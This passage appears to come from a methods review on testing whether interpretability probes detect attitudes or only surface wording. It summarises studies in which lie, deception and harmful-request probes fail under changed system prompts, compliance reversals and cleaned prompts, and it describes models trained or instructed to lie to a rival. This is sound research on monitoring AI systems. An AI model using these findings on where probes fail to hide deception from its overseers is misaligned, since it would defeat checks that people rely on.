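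The nearest equivalent for attitudes needs several versions of each scenario. The researcher gives all versions of a scenario the same random label, then puts some in the training set and others in the test set. A high test score would show that the probe can recognise individual scenarios, which is one more reason to split the real data by scenario.

### Content-free directions

Difference vectors can't memorise the way a neural network can, and studies of evaluation awareness build them on one set of prompts and test them on another. Noël therefore scrambled the construction of the vector and left the test set unchanged.

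Manek's vectors came from 204 questions, each with two opposite answers. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, the original vector is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël multiplied each difference by a random sign:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ either +1 or −1

Any consistent difference between the answers now mostly cancels out, so d is a content-free direction. Noël scored 200 of these directions per case the same way as the published vectors, by the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Across four models and the two prompt formats in Manek's released code, the average content-free score was 70% to 116% of the published vector's score.

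For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, about two standard deviations above the content-free average in one format (0.148) but only 0.005 above it in the other (0.206). For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the content-free average in both formats (0.220 and 0.203). Three of the four models had published scores two standard deviations above their content-free average in only one format, and the fourth did in neither.

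A figure of 70% doesn't mean that confounds cause 70% of the score. If content-free scores hardly varied, even a vector slightly above their average would be convincing, so Noël also gives the distance from that average in standard deviations.

It may seem odd that a meaningless direction can score so well. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of the two kinds of test prompt, and let tr(Σ) be the variance within each kind, added up over all dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the two kinds, in standard deviations, is d′, and on average

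d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ), with AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

If the prompts differed by one standard deviation along only one of 4,096 equally variable dimensions, the ratio would be 1/4,096, and a typical random direction would get an AUROC of 0.504. But multiple-choice questions and ordinary requests differ along many dimensions. With a ratio of 1/16, a typical direction gets 0.57. Noël's measurements predict an average of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599, counting reversed rankings as successes. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the score further.

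The control also depends on how a researcher makes the direction meaningless. Noël tried random vectors that change gradually from layer to layer, as real ones do. With Noël's own vectors, six of seven models scored below the average for these random vectors, but only three scored below the average for permuted labels. The random vectors changed faster across distant layers, so they had more chances to score highly at one layer.

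Random signs also have a limitation, because they don't fully cancel the original direction. With 204 questions, it keeps a random weight of around 7%, while the noise is no larger than in the original average, so the result is about as noisy as the difference for a single question. This is harmless for Manek's questions, where a single difference is a poor guide to the full vector. But if the pairs were identical tasks in two fixed framings, every difference would be nearly the same, and random signs would mostly return the original vector or its reverse. A score that ignores the sign would then be nearly as high as the real one, however good the vector was.

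### Probes that beat the baselines

Surface baselines don't always come close to the accuracy of probes. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a request requires of an AI system. This isn't an attitude, but it raises the same question about wording. Each request has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so guessing would give 12.5%.

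Choo and colleagues trained all classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. They wrote many of these in families. Each family shares a broad scenario and has one request for each of the eight label combinations. They kept each family in one split, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising the topic. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request itself states the number of cables.

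| Classifier | Main test | Misleading requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probes in four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On the main test, the best baseline scored only 7 to 9 points below the probes, which would have left considerable doubt on its own. On the misleading requests, the probes' lead grew to 20 to 24 points. Adding character sequences to the text classifier helped on the main test but hurt slightly on the misleading requests, presumably because a more flexible classifier also learns more of the misleading cues.

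The probes also lost 30 to 34 points, either because they relied partly on the same cues or because these requests were harder to classify in general. The selection of requests may also have favoured the probes. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Choo and colleagues kept only those whose labels another language model could work out independently. This removed ambiguous requests, but it also selected for requests that language models can understand, with no similar check that a classifier based on word counts could label them. The result is still good evidence that the probes use more than the features in these baselines.

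### The baseline as a filter

Researchers can also use a baseline while still writing the stimuli. McKenzie and colleagues did this after GPT-4o's high-stakes and low-stakes messages turned out to rely on particular words. They trained a word-count classifier, looked at the words that influenced it most, and removed the messages containing the worst of them. Words like "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" had indicated high stakes, and "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" had indicated low stakes.

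The classifier's accuracy on the training data was 88.9%. McKenzie and colleagues don't say whether they measured this before or after removing the messages. If it was after, most labels could still be predicted from words alone. If it was before, the figure doesn't show how much the filter helped. Training a new classifier on the remaining messages and testing it on held-out ones would show whether words still predict the labels. Filtering may take several rounds, because once "crisis" is gone, a classifier can rely on the next most predictive word.

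The filter can also remove too much. Emergencies do have high stakes, so removing every message that contains the word "emergency" may leave mostly borderline cases. And if a researcher removes all the test items that a word classifier gets right, that classifier will score 0% on the rest. The probe will then look impressive by comparison, but only because of this selection.

McKenzie and colleagues also varied features that could become confounds. Their roughly 8,000 messages are in English, French, German or Hindi, range from about 20 to about 200 words, and have a casual, overly polite, angry or vulnerable tone. Some are questions or prompts to a language model, and others are replies or statements in the third person. The instructions were to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages in pairs that were as similar as possible. The researchers then trained probes on one variety, such as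 short messages, and tested them on another, such as long ones. None of the four features had a significant effect on accuracy.

This is reassuring about length and tone, since a probe that only detected anger would have trouble with polite messages. It is weaker evidence about vocabulary, because "crisis" can occur in a message of any length or tone. The comparison between languages is a stricter test, because a probe trained on English can't succeed in Hindi by relying on English spelling. But language models often represent a word and its translation similarly, so the probe could still respond to the idea of a crisis wherever it comes up.

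Finally, they trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same artificial messages and tested it on real conversations from other datasets, where it did much worse than the probe. The real conversations have quite different vocabularies, so the probe must have learned something that carries over better than word frequencies do.

### What a baseline score shows

A high score from a surface-feature baseline means the data can't distinguish a probe that detects the attitude from one that detects the words. It doesn't show that the probe uses words. Suppose the telltale words and the attitude agree in 99% of 400 texts. A perfect detector of the attitude and a perfect detector of the words would then disagree on only four texts, and their scores would be nearly identical. A word-count AUROC of 0.993 is compatible with either explanation. A probe that scores far below the word-count baseline, as most evaluation-awareness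 vectors do, is also ambiguous, because it might be detecting either the attitude or the words imperfectly.

A weak baseline can mean that the stimuli are well matched, or that the researcher tried the wrong features. Tsatsos's character-based classifier scored only 0.728 because XSTest has alarming words in both conditions. Nguyen and colleagues' length baseline scored 0.584 on data whose conditions can be told apart almost perfectly by their words. Running the same baseline on stimuli with a known confound, where it should do well, is a useful check.

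A baseline can also be weak because it was trained on too few texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-based classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000. A word-based classifier for fear has to learn separately that "erase", "delete" and "wipe" all point to fear, while the language model already represents them as similar. With 100 scenarios, a probe may beat the word-based classifier simply because it recognises synonyms.

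*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline. This is a good minimum standard when the baselines are simple, but it is easy to read too much into the gap. Baez and colleagues say that the Llama probes must capture at least some structure "not recoverable from text alone". But the model computes its activations from the text, so anything they reveal about the text is recoverable from it in principle. Word counts failed to recover this structure, but a language model reading the text may well succeed. Very few probes would pass if such a reader counted as a baseline. When McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B itself to judge the stakes from the text, its average AUROC was 0.929, slightly above the 0.916 of the probe on its activations.

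A gap doesn't show that the model uses the information either. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* treats the gap as a gain in prediction, not as evidence of causation.

Sentence embeddings are the hardest baseline to interpret because they already carry meaning. Choo and colleagues used E5, a separate language model that turns a whole text into one vector. If such a vector identifies fearful scenarios as well as a probe does, that result doesn't establish a surface confound, because the vector may encode the threat itself. The result doesn't undermine a claim that the probe detects threatening situations, but it matters much more for a claim that the probed model is itself in a fearful state. E5 only encodes the text and would produce the same vector whichever model the threat was aimed at.

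## Test sets that separate the surface feature from the attitude

A surface baseline can show that words alone would separate the conditions, but not whether a probe relies on them. Testing that requires a stress-test set, in which the researcher either holds the suspected feature constant across the conditions or reverses its usual relation to the attitude. The researcher then applies the trained probe to this set and checks whether the probe's scores follow the feature or the attitude.

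Suppose that a fear probe's training scenarios mention erasing almost only in the fearful condition. Here are two invented test pairs:

| | Fearful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| "Erase" held constant | "The engineers will erase you tonight." | "The engineers will erase logs tonight." |
| "Erase" reversed | "By tomorrow nothing of you remains." | "The engineers will erase logs tonight." |

In the first pair, both texts contain the word, so the probe can't use it to tell them apart. In the second, only the neutral text contains it, so a probe that detects the word will score the neutral text higher for the attitude.

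### Building the set

1. Choose one suspected feature. The most predictive words in a surface baseline are good candidates.
2. Write one set of pairs that holds the feature constant and another that reverses it. Keep everything else as close to the training texts as possible.
3. Apply the surface baseline to both sets without retraining it. It should score about 0.5 on the first set and well below 0.5 on the second. Have readers confirm that the fearful texts still contain a threat and the neutral ones don't.
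4. Score both sets with the original probe, again without retraining it or choosing a new layer.
5. Score a third set, written in the same style as the other two, in which the feature and the attitude agree as they did in training. If the probe fails here as well, the new style is a likelier cause than the feature.

### Reading the score

| AUROC | Feature held constant | Feature reversed |
|---|---|---|
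| Near 1 | The probe detects the attitude, or another feature that accompanies it | The same, and this outweighs the suspected feature |
| Near 0.5 | The probe relied on the suspected feature, or the texts are too unfamiliar | The attitude and the feature cancel out, or neither affects the score |
| Near 0 | This set reverses some other feature | The probe follows the feature |

A probe can score near 1 without detecting the attitude. In both invented pairs, "you" appears only in the fearful text, so a probe for that word would pass both tests. A probe that does detect the attitude can also score near 0.5 on a reversed set. In the earlier length example, a direction with a cosine of 0.95 with the attitude scored 0.50 when the length gap reversed.

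It is easy to misread a score near 0 as a sign that the model has lost or hidden the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a counterexample from its game with an ally and a rival. Training rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling the ally the value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and telling the rival the opposite. With the ally, the true value and the answer that the game calls for are the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. With the rival they are opposites, and any pair that a probe ranks correctly by one label it ranks wrongly by the other:

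AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the called-for answer = 1

On conversations with the rival, the probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the called-for answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth, so the truth was still in the activations.

When two labels agree throughout the training data, a probe may still follow the right one. Two other models, after similar training, gave the rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Researchers therefore have to test which label each probe follows rather than infer it from the training data.

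### Eight lie detectors under one system prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, one of them in two versions. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once under each of two system prompts. One prompt called the model a helpful assistant, and the other gave it one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, the model said no as the assistant and yes as the conspiracy theorist.

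The text of the system prompt is a perfect surface confound here, since every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the character prompt. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the characters:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt |
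|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful (PCA) | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat answer pairs | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
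| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |

Two probes that had looked good fell below chance. The DolusChat probe hardly changed, which makes sense because it was trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

Another test suggests that the probes whose scores fell had mostly not learned the text of the system prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the assistant prompt, so the prompt's text was again useless as a clue. The average over all the probes, including a new one the researchers introduced, was then 0.798, compared with 0.778 when the two prompts differed and 0.676 when both answers followed the character prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 with the shared assistant prompt.

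Holding the text constant therefore did little harm on average, but the PCA probe fell from 0.921 to 0.602 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, so it may well have depended on the prompt's text. The bigger change is in which answer the prompt calls for. The model would normally give the true answer after the assistant prompt and the false one after a character prompt.

Existing data can sometimes separate the effect of an instruction to lie from that of the lie itself, without any new texts. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told Gemma 3 models to answer questions falsely, but in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model may have given the correct answer anyway. When Kumar scored these examples separately, the probe's AUROC in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.998 for the successful lies and 0.999 for the rest. In the 27-billion-parameter model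 it was 1.000 and 0.998. The probe evidently responded to the instruction whether or not the model obeyed it. Kumar points out that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive or merely recognising the prompt.

### Likelihood, belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues then built three sets that each reverse the relation between truth and one other concept:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, most of them answered falsely, the model is more likely to give the false answer to the next question than the true one.
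- **A character's belief.** The system prompt says that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the false one follows it, "[11]". Other items require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal which answer is true.

Likelihood, compliance and agreement with Nora can mislead a probe in the same way as surface features such as the text of the system prompt, and researchers can test for them with the same method. They are not surface features themselves, because likelihood depends on the model, and judging compliance or agreement requires understanding the prompt.

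On Llama, the likelihood scores ranged from 0.399 to 1.000 and the belief scores from 0.000 to 1.000. Compliance was the hardest test, with eight of the nine probe versions scoring between 0.032 and 0.393, so they mostly ranked the obedient false answer as the more truthful one. The ninth, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956, but this is hardly a success because it had ranked most of the characters' answers the wrong way round (0.196).

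Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a probe will pass another. The DolusChat probe was the most stable when the system prompt changed, yet it had the lowest compliance score, 0.032. The score also depends on the model, since a probe trained on the same data for Gemma 3 27B scored 0.989 on compliance.

A result on Gemma 4 31B suggests that some confounds are still unknown. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the characters with different system prompts, but only 0.171 with the same character prompt. None of the three tested concepts seems to explain the low score. One possible explanation is that a model speaking as a conspiracy theorist calls a true answer a lie when asked the follow-up question. The belief test might miss this because Nora is a much less developed character, who believes one wrong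 sum and doesn't have to say it.

### Repairing the training data with reversed examples

If a probe fails because two properties always occurred together in its training data, the obvious remedy is to add examples in which they don't. Von Klinski and colleagues started from the probe trained on true and false statements in chat format. They added questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with a system prompt telling the model to always answer "No". The data include both "Yes" and "No" answers, and the label depends only on the facts. The model gave the obedient false answer more than 99% of the probability, so in these examples the false answer, rather than the true one, is both likely and compliant.

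The repaired probe scored 0.980 with different system prompts, 0.976 with the same one, and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. The perfect scores are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, because they designed the training data to remove exactly those confounds. The results on the characters are better evidence, since none of the training examples involves a character. They also tested each change in turn:

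| Version of the probe | Same character prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Activation from the end-of-answer marker instead of the last word | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Reversed examples added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Choosing a different token produced most of the improvement on the characters. The reversed examples raised the score there further and produced almost all of the improvement on compliance.

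The repair was less complete in other models. On Gemma 3 27B, the repaired probe averaged 0.900 with the same character prompt, but only 0.693 with a wizard from Harry Potter. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that fictional worlds are harder because training texts describe them so extensively that facts about them mix with facts about the real world.

Reversed examples also at least partly explain the jump from 0.006 to 1.000 in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The second probe was trained on conversations with both the rival and the ally, but it also had about twice as many examples, and the paper has no comparison with equal numbers. More conversations with the ally couldn't have separated the two labels, but they could have changed which one the probe followed.

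The repaired score of 1.000 may also depend on a surface feature. The system prompt states the bit ("The access flag is currently set to 1"), so the probe could be reading a copy of that digit. The paper checked this with prompts in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive the rival, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. The later layers therefore represent more than a copied digit, although this model lied to the rival only part of the time.

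Training on varied texts can also make a probe robust to style. Kumar's probe for the largest Gemma 3 model fell to chance when the answers were in styles such as slang or pirate talk. After Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic texts to the training data, its average AUROC on four unseen styles was 0.983, and the figure for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.979. But the conditions still differed in their instructions, so these results don't show that the probe detects lying.

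A successful repair also helps to locate the original fault. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed this diagnosis for systems that had failed deliberately difficult language tests. They trained each system on a small amount of the difficult data and tested it again. Some tests stopped being difficult, which suggests a gap in the original training data, but others stayed difficult. If a probe succeeds after training on a few reversed examples, the activations already contained the information it needed. But the repair requires labelled examples of the reversed case, and a developer who has never caught a model lying may not have any.

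### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Probes for harmful requests depend more directly on wording than lie detectors do, which mostly had trouble with concepts such as compliance. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on several models and got accuracies above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how typical each word or short phrase is of each class, got between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from other datasets.

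Wang and colleagues then tested directly, in three ways, whether the probes rely on wording.

They first had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each harmful prompt with something harmless while preserving its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes' accuracy on these cleaned prompts was 8% to 37%, so they still flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful. The caption confusingly describes accuracy on the cleaned prompts as remaining high, but the paper's discussion treats the flagged prompts as errors, and its next experiment only makes sense if they are.

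Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The probes now correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on how harmful requests are phrased.

The third test used the harmless half of XSTest, with its alarming words in innocent questions. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these.

The cleaned prompts are strong evidence that much of the score doesn't depend on harm, but they make the problem look more general than it is. They are near copies of prompts in the probes' training datasets, so a probe that had partly memorised those prompts would flag them too. The high accuracy on the paraphrases is also less conclusive than it looks, because all of them were harmless and the probes may simply classify most unfamiliar text as harmless. Their low accuracy on harmful prompts from other datasets fits this explanation.

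Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether prompts were harmful. The models were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on two datasets that were new to the probes and that the probes had handled badly, so the models could apparently recognise harm even where the probes didn't. Classifiers based on word counts also do well on the original prompts, so it would have been useful to ask the models about the cleaned prompts too.

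### False statements without deception

For deception, a test set can also contain false statements made without intent to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B this way, one trained on honest and dishonest instructions and one on role-play. In their test sets, the model says something false as a joke, as part of a game, in character, or because someone has asked it to repeat a line. For example, an actor rehearsing a scene recites a student's excuse that "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." All of the responses count as honest, so any that a probe flags is a false positive.

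| Task | False positives |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing or translating someone's lie | Below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the role-play probe |

Gupta and colleagues infer that these probes respond to role-play, false information or texts about deception, rather than to an intent to deceive. The first row supports this, but the second row is harder to interpret. Paraphrases and translations repeat a lie as a recital does, but caused far fewer false alarms. This may be because the model surrounds them with honest remarks about the task, which lower the average over all tokens. The alien set may not test falsehood much, since in the paper's example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country on Earth.

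Gupta and colleagues also changed how they applied the instruction probe. It was trained on unfinished statements without their last five tokens, but the test averages over the whole response. They limit their conclusion to these two probes under these conditions.

Researchers also can't calculate an AUROC for a set with only one condition. They can report a false-positive rate, but it depends on where they put the threshold, and a threshold that suits one dataset can be badly wrong for another. Tsatsos's threshold caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Adding real lies told in the same sarcastic or theatrical style would solve this, since researchers could then check whether the lies score higher than the jokes.

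Harmless texts without the suspected feature are also worth including. Tsatsos's probes flagged roughly a third of the innocent prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions at the same threshold. This suggests that the false alarms came from the alarming content rather than a threshold that was too low for all prompts.

### How much an unnatural test set can show

A probe can fail these tests and still work well on ordinary conversations, because few users will ever see a conspiracy theorist give a factual answer about the Moon landing, or a model get a sum wrong but the brackets right. If the claim is only that the probe catches most lies in a certain kind of traffic, a sample of that traffic is the right test. A claim that the probe detects lying in general needs these tests as well, because a model that someone has ordered to lie is both obedient and dishonest, and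 a lie detector should catch it.

Unfamiliarity is a more serious objection. These sets contain a lot of text that the model wouldn't have written in that context, and a probe may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the suspected feature. But unfamiliarity alone should make the scores less informative and push the AUROC towards 0.5. It wouldn't normally produce a consistent reversal, such as the 0.032 on compliance or the 0.171 on Gemma 4. It might have explained the instruction probe's 0.438, but the same probe scored 0.819 in the test with the assistant prompt, where half of the answers were also out of place.

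These test sets also tend to change several things at once. The shared character prompt removes the prompt's text as a clue and reverses both likelihood and compliance, so we can't tell which of these changes caused a drop in the score. That is why von Klinski and colleagues needed the three narrower sets. Even those don't perfectly isolate a single change. In the likelihood quiz, the false answer also earns the point, so it arguably complies with the rules of the game.

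Lu avoided artificial prompts by looking for conflicts in a model's answers. Lu took questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, and asked the model to judge one answer of each kind. The model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. The useful cases are the correct answers it confidently rejects and the wrong answers it confidently endorses.

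Lu computed a difference vector from maths questions and tested it on questions about films, then did the reverse, in four models. In all eight comparisons, the vector ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. A vector for correctness should rank the correct answers higher, so this one followed the model's opinion. In a related analysis that separated opinion from correctness, the direction for the model's opinion still transferred between subjects after controls for length and likelihood. The conflicts between opinion and correctness arose without any role-play or quiz, though Lu doesn't claim that the selected questions are typical.

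The equivalent for a surface feature is to search ordinary texts for exceptions, such as fearful messages without a word for deletion and neutral messages with one. If the presence of the word matches the presence of the attitude in 99% of 10,000 texts, the other 100 are exceptions. If 50 of those are fearful and 50 are neutral, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish a probe for the attitude from a probe for the word.

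But someone has to check the labels of these exceptions by hand. If 50 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, nearly all of those texts will be among the 100 exceptions, because a wrong label makes an ordinary text look like an exception. With half of the exceptions mislabelled in each condition, even a perfect detector of the attitude would score only 0.5.

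## Removing surface directions from the activations afterwards

Researchers can estimate what a surface feature contributes to the activations and subtract it. This is useful when they can't rewrite the stimuli or choose better ones, for example because someone else published the data or because matching leaves only a handful of texts, as it did with Nabi's maths problems.

### Projecting out a direction

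Let d be the direction of a surface feature, scaled to length 1. For text length, the researcher could find it by subtracting the mean activation of short neutral texts from that of long neutral texts. Projecting d out of a difference vector v gives

v′ = v − (v · d)d

The dot product v · d measures how far v extends along d, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. In the earlier two-dimensional example, v was (1, 3) and the length direction was (0, 1), so

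v′ = (1, 3) − 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 0)

The original vector had an AUROC of 0.99, 0.59 or 0.04, depending on the length gap in the test data. The corrected vector had an AUROC of 0.76 in all three cases.

This works so well because the two directions are at right angles. Suppose their cosine is 0.6 instead, with the attitude u at (1, 0) and length d at (0.6, 0.8). If the fearful texts are again 1 unit higher on the attitude and 3 units higher on length, v is u + 3d = (2.8, 2.4), and projecting out d leaves (0.64, −0.48). Length no longer affects the score, but the projection also removes the part of the attitude that lies along d, so the attitude shifts the score by only 0.8 units instead of 1, and the AUROC is 0.71. With a cosine of 0.95, the AUROC would be 0.59.

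The corrected vector is also better for detection than for steering. It equals u − 0.6d, so adding it to an activation raises the attitude but makes the activation more like that of a shorter text. The researcher would want u itself for steering.

To remove several directions from an activation v at once, the researcher orthonormalizes them, puts the resulting vectors in the columns of a matrix U, and computes v′ = v − UUᵀv.

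### Regression on a measured feature

Regression can recover u if the researcher has measured the surface feature. The model for each activation is

a = c + t·v + L·b + e

Here t is 1 for fearful texts and 0 for neutral ones, L is the length in tokens, and e is noise. Least squares finds the vectors c, v and b that fit best. The vector v is the estimated difference between fearful and neutral texts of equal length, and b is the estimated effect of one extra token.

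A regression that estimates the effect of length has to include the condition as a predictor. Suppose that fearful texts average 80 tokens and neutral ones 50, with a standard deviation of 15 in each condition and equal numbers of both. The attitude reading is 1 unit higher for fearful texts, and length has no effect on it. A regression on length alone still gives a slope of 1/60 of a unit per token, because longer texts are more often fearful. Correcting for the 30-token difference then removes half of the attitude gap.

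When the regression includes the condition, least squares gives the right v on average if length has a linear effect that is the same in both conditions. But the start marker's share of attention falls quickly at first and then slowly as a text gets longer, so a straight line may fit poorly. Adding the logarithm of the length, or a separate term for each range of lengths, helps. If the two conditions barely overlap in length, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate the activations for a short fearful text.

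Regression corrects only for features the researcher measures. As with balanced stimuli, scores along v can still depend on length, so a researcher who wants a detector can then project b out of v.

### Linear concept erasure

Even after researchers project out one direction, a probe may still find the feature elsewhere in the activations. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection to address this. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, projects its weight direction out of all the activations, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new classifier does no better than chance. This may take dozens of rounds, and each one removes a dimension that may also carry other information.

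LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does this in one step. It rests on a theorem: if the average activation is the same with and without the feature, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under the usual training losses, and the reverse also holds. For a yes-or-no feature, such as email or chat layout, the formula is

a′ = a − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − m) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

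δ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the feature, m is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The fraction estimates how strongly this activation shows the feature, with the same weighting as Fisher's discriminant, and the formula then subtracts that amount of δ. Among all linear corrections that make the two averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute δ and Σ, and approximate for new texts from the same source.

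The guarantee covers only the surface feature, so LEACE can also remove part of the attitude. If 80% of the emails and 20% of the chat messages are fearful, δ contains 0.6 of the attitude gap as well as the layout difference, and LEACE treats both as layout. The researcher can avoid this by computing δ separately for fearful and neutral texts and averaging the results. But then the guarantee no longer holds for the whole dataset, because a classifier can still predict the layout from fear.

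LEACE also leaves non-linear traces of surface features in the activations. Suppose that along some direction all short texts have the value 0, while half of the long ones have +1 and half have −1. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing along that direction, but squaring the values separates long texts from short ones perfectly. A linear probe can't use this pattern, but a small neural network or the model's later layers can.

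### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

The best-known use of projection in this field is in the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, which removes directions without naming any particular surface feature. They built their vectors in five steps:

1. Claude wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The topics include "A neighbor wants to install a fence" and "A tenant receives an eviction notice". Besides banning words for the emotion, the prompt asked for a mix of first-person and third-person narration. The team read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the right one.
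2. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token on.
3. They averaged over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean over the 171 emotions.
4. They had a model write neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant about coding, facts, work tasks and similar subjects. The prompt ruled out any feeling, even pleasantries such as "Great question!" They ran PCA on the activations for these dialogues and kept the top components, enough to explain 50% of the variance.
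5. They projected those components out of every emotion vector.

The first three steps provide most of the control over surface features. Every emotion has the same number of stories on every topic, so topic cancels as any crossed feature does. The team added the last two steps after noticing that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the readings. The projection smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, but the main findings also held for the raw vectors.

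Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a test that gives better evidence against surface explanations than the projection does. They gave the model messages that differed only in a number, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading for "afraid" increased and the one for "calm" fell. Length and vocabulary hardly change between these messages, so they can't explain the result.

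PCA on the neutral dialogues can only find directions for variation that the dialogues contain. In two of the five "nervous" stories that the paper prints, a character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, and in two of the five "surprised" ones a jaw goes slack. If such gestures are common in the full set, they are part of the vectors. A dialogue about code contains neither gesture, so PCA won't find a direction for them. Sofroniew and colleagues say that some confounds from the dataset probably remain. They also caution that probes built from stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion" (quoted in Hollowell, 2026, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*).

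The projection may also remove part of what the researcher is looking for if some emotion remains in the dialogues. The dialogues use the same 100 topics as the stories, and a topic such as an eviction notice is hard to discuss without any emotional content.

Other studies have changed the neutral texts. *The geometry of yes*, a study of sycophancy, used 600 neutral stories on the same 50 topics as its emotional ones. Stories are a better reference than dialogues because they vary in the same ways as the stimuli, for example in how much of the text is speech. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used only 40 neutral stories, from which PCA can find at most 39 directions, even if neutral text varies in more ways. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulations, used 250. With its corrected vectors, the right emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th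 by chance. This shows that the vectors work, but showing that the projection helped would require a comparison with the raw vectors.

### Raw and corrected vectors in open models

Two studies make that comparison. Hollowell repeated Anthropic's procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, with 205,200 new stories written by Claude and 500 neutral dialogues. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used two small Qwen2.5 models and real comments from GoEmotions, a dataset with emotion labels. They built vectors for eight emotions from 7,417 comments and ran PCA on 12,810 neutral ones.

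| Measure | Raw | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues: AUROC for telling emotions apart, 0.5B model | 0.616 | 0.883 |
| The same, 3B model | 0.611 | 0.891 |
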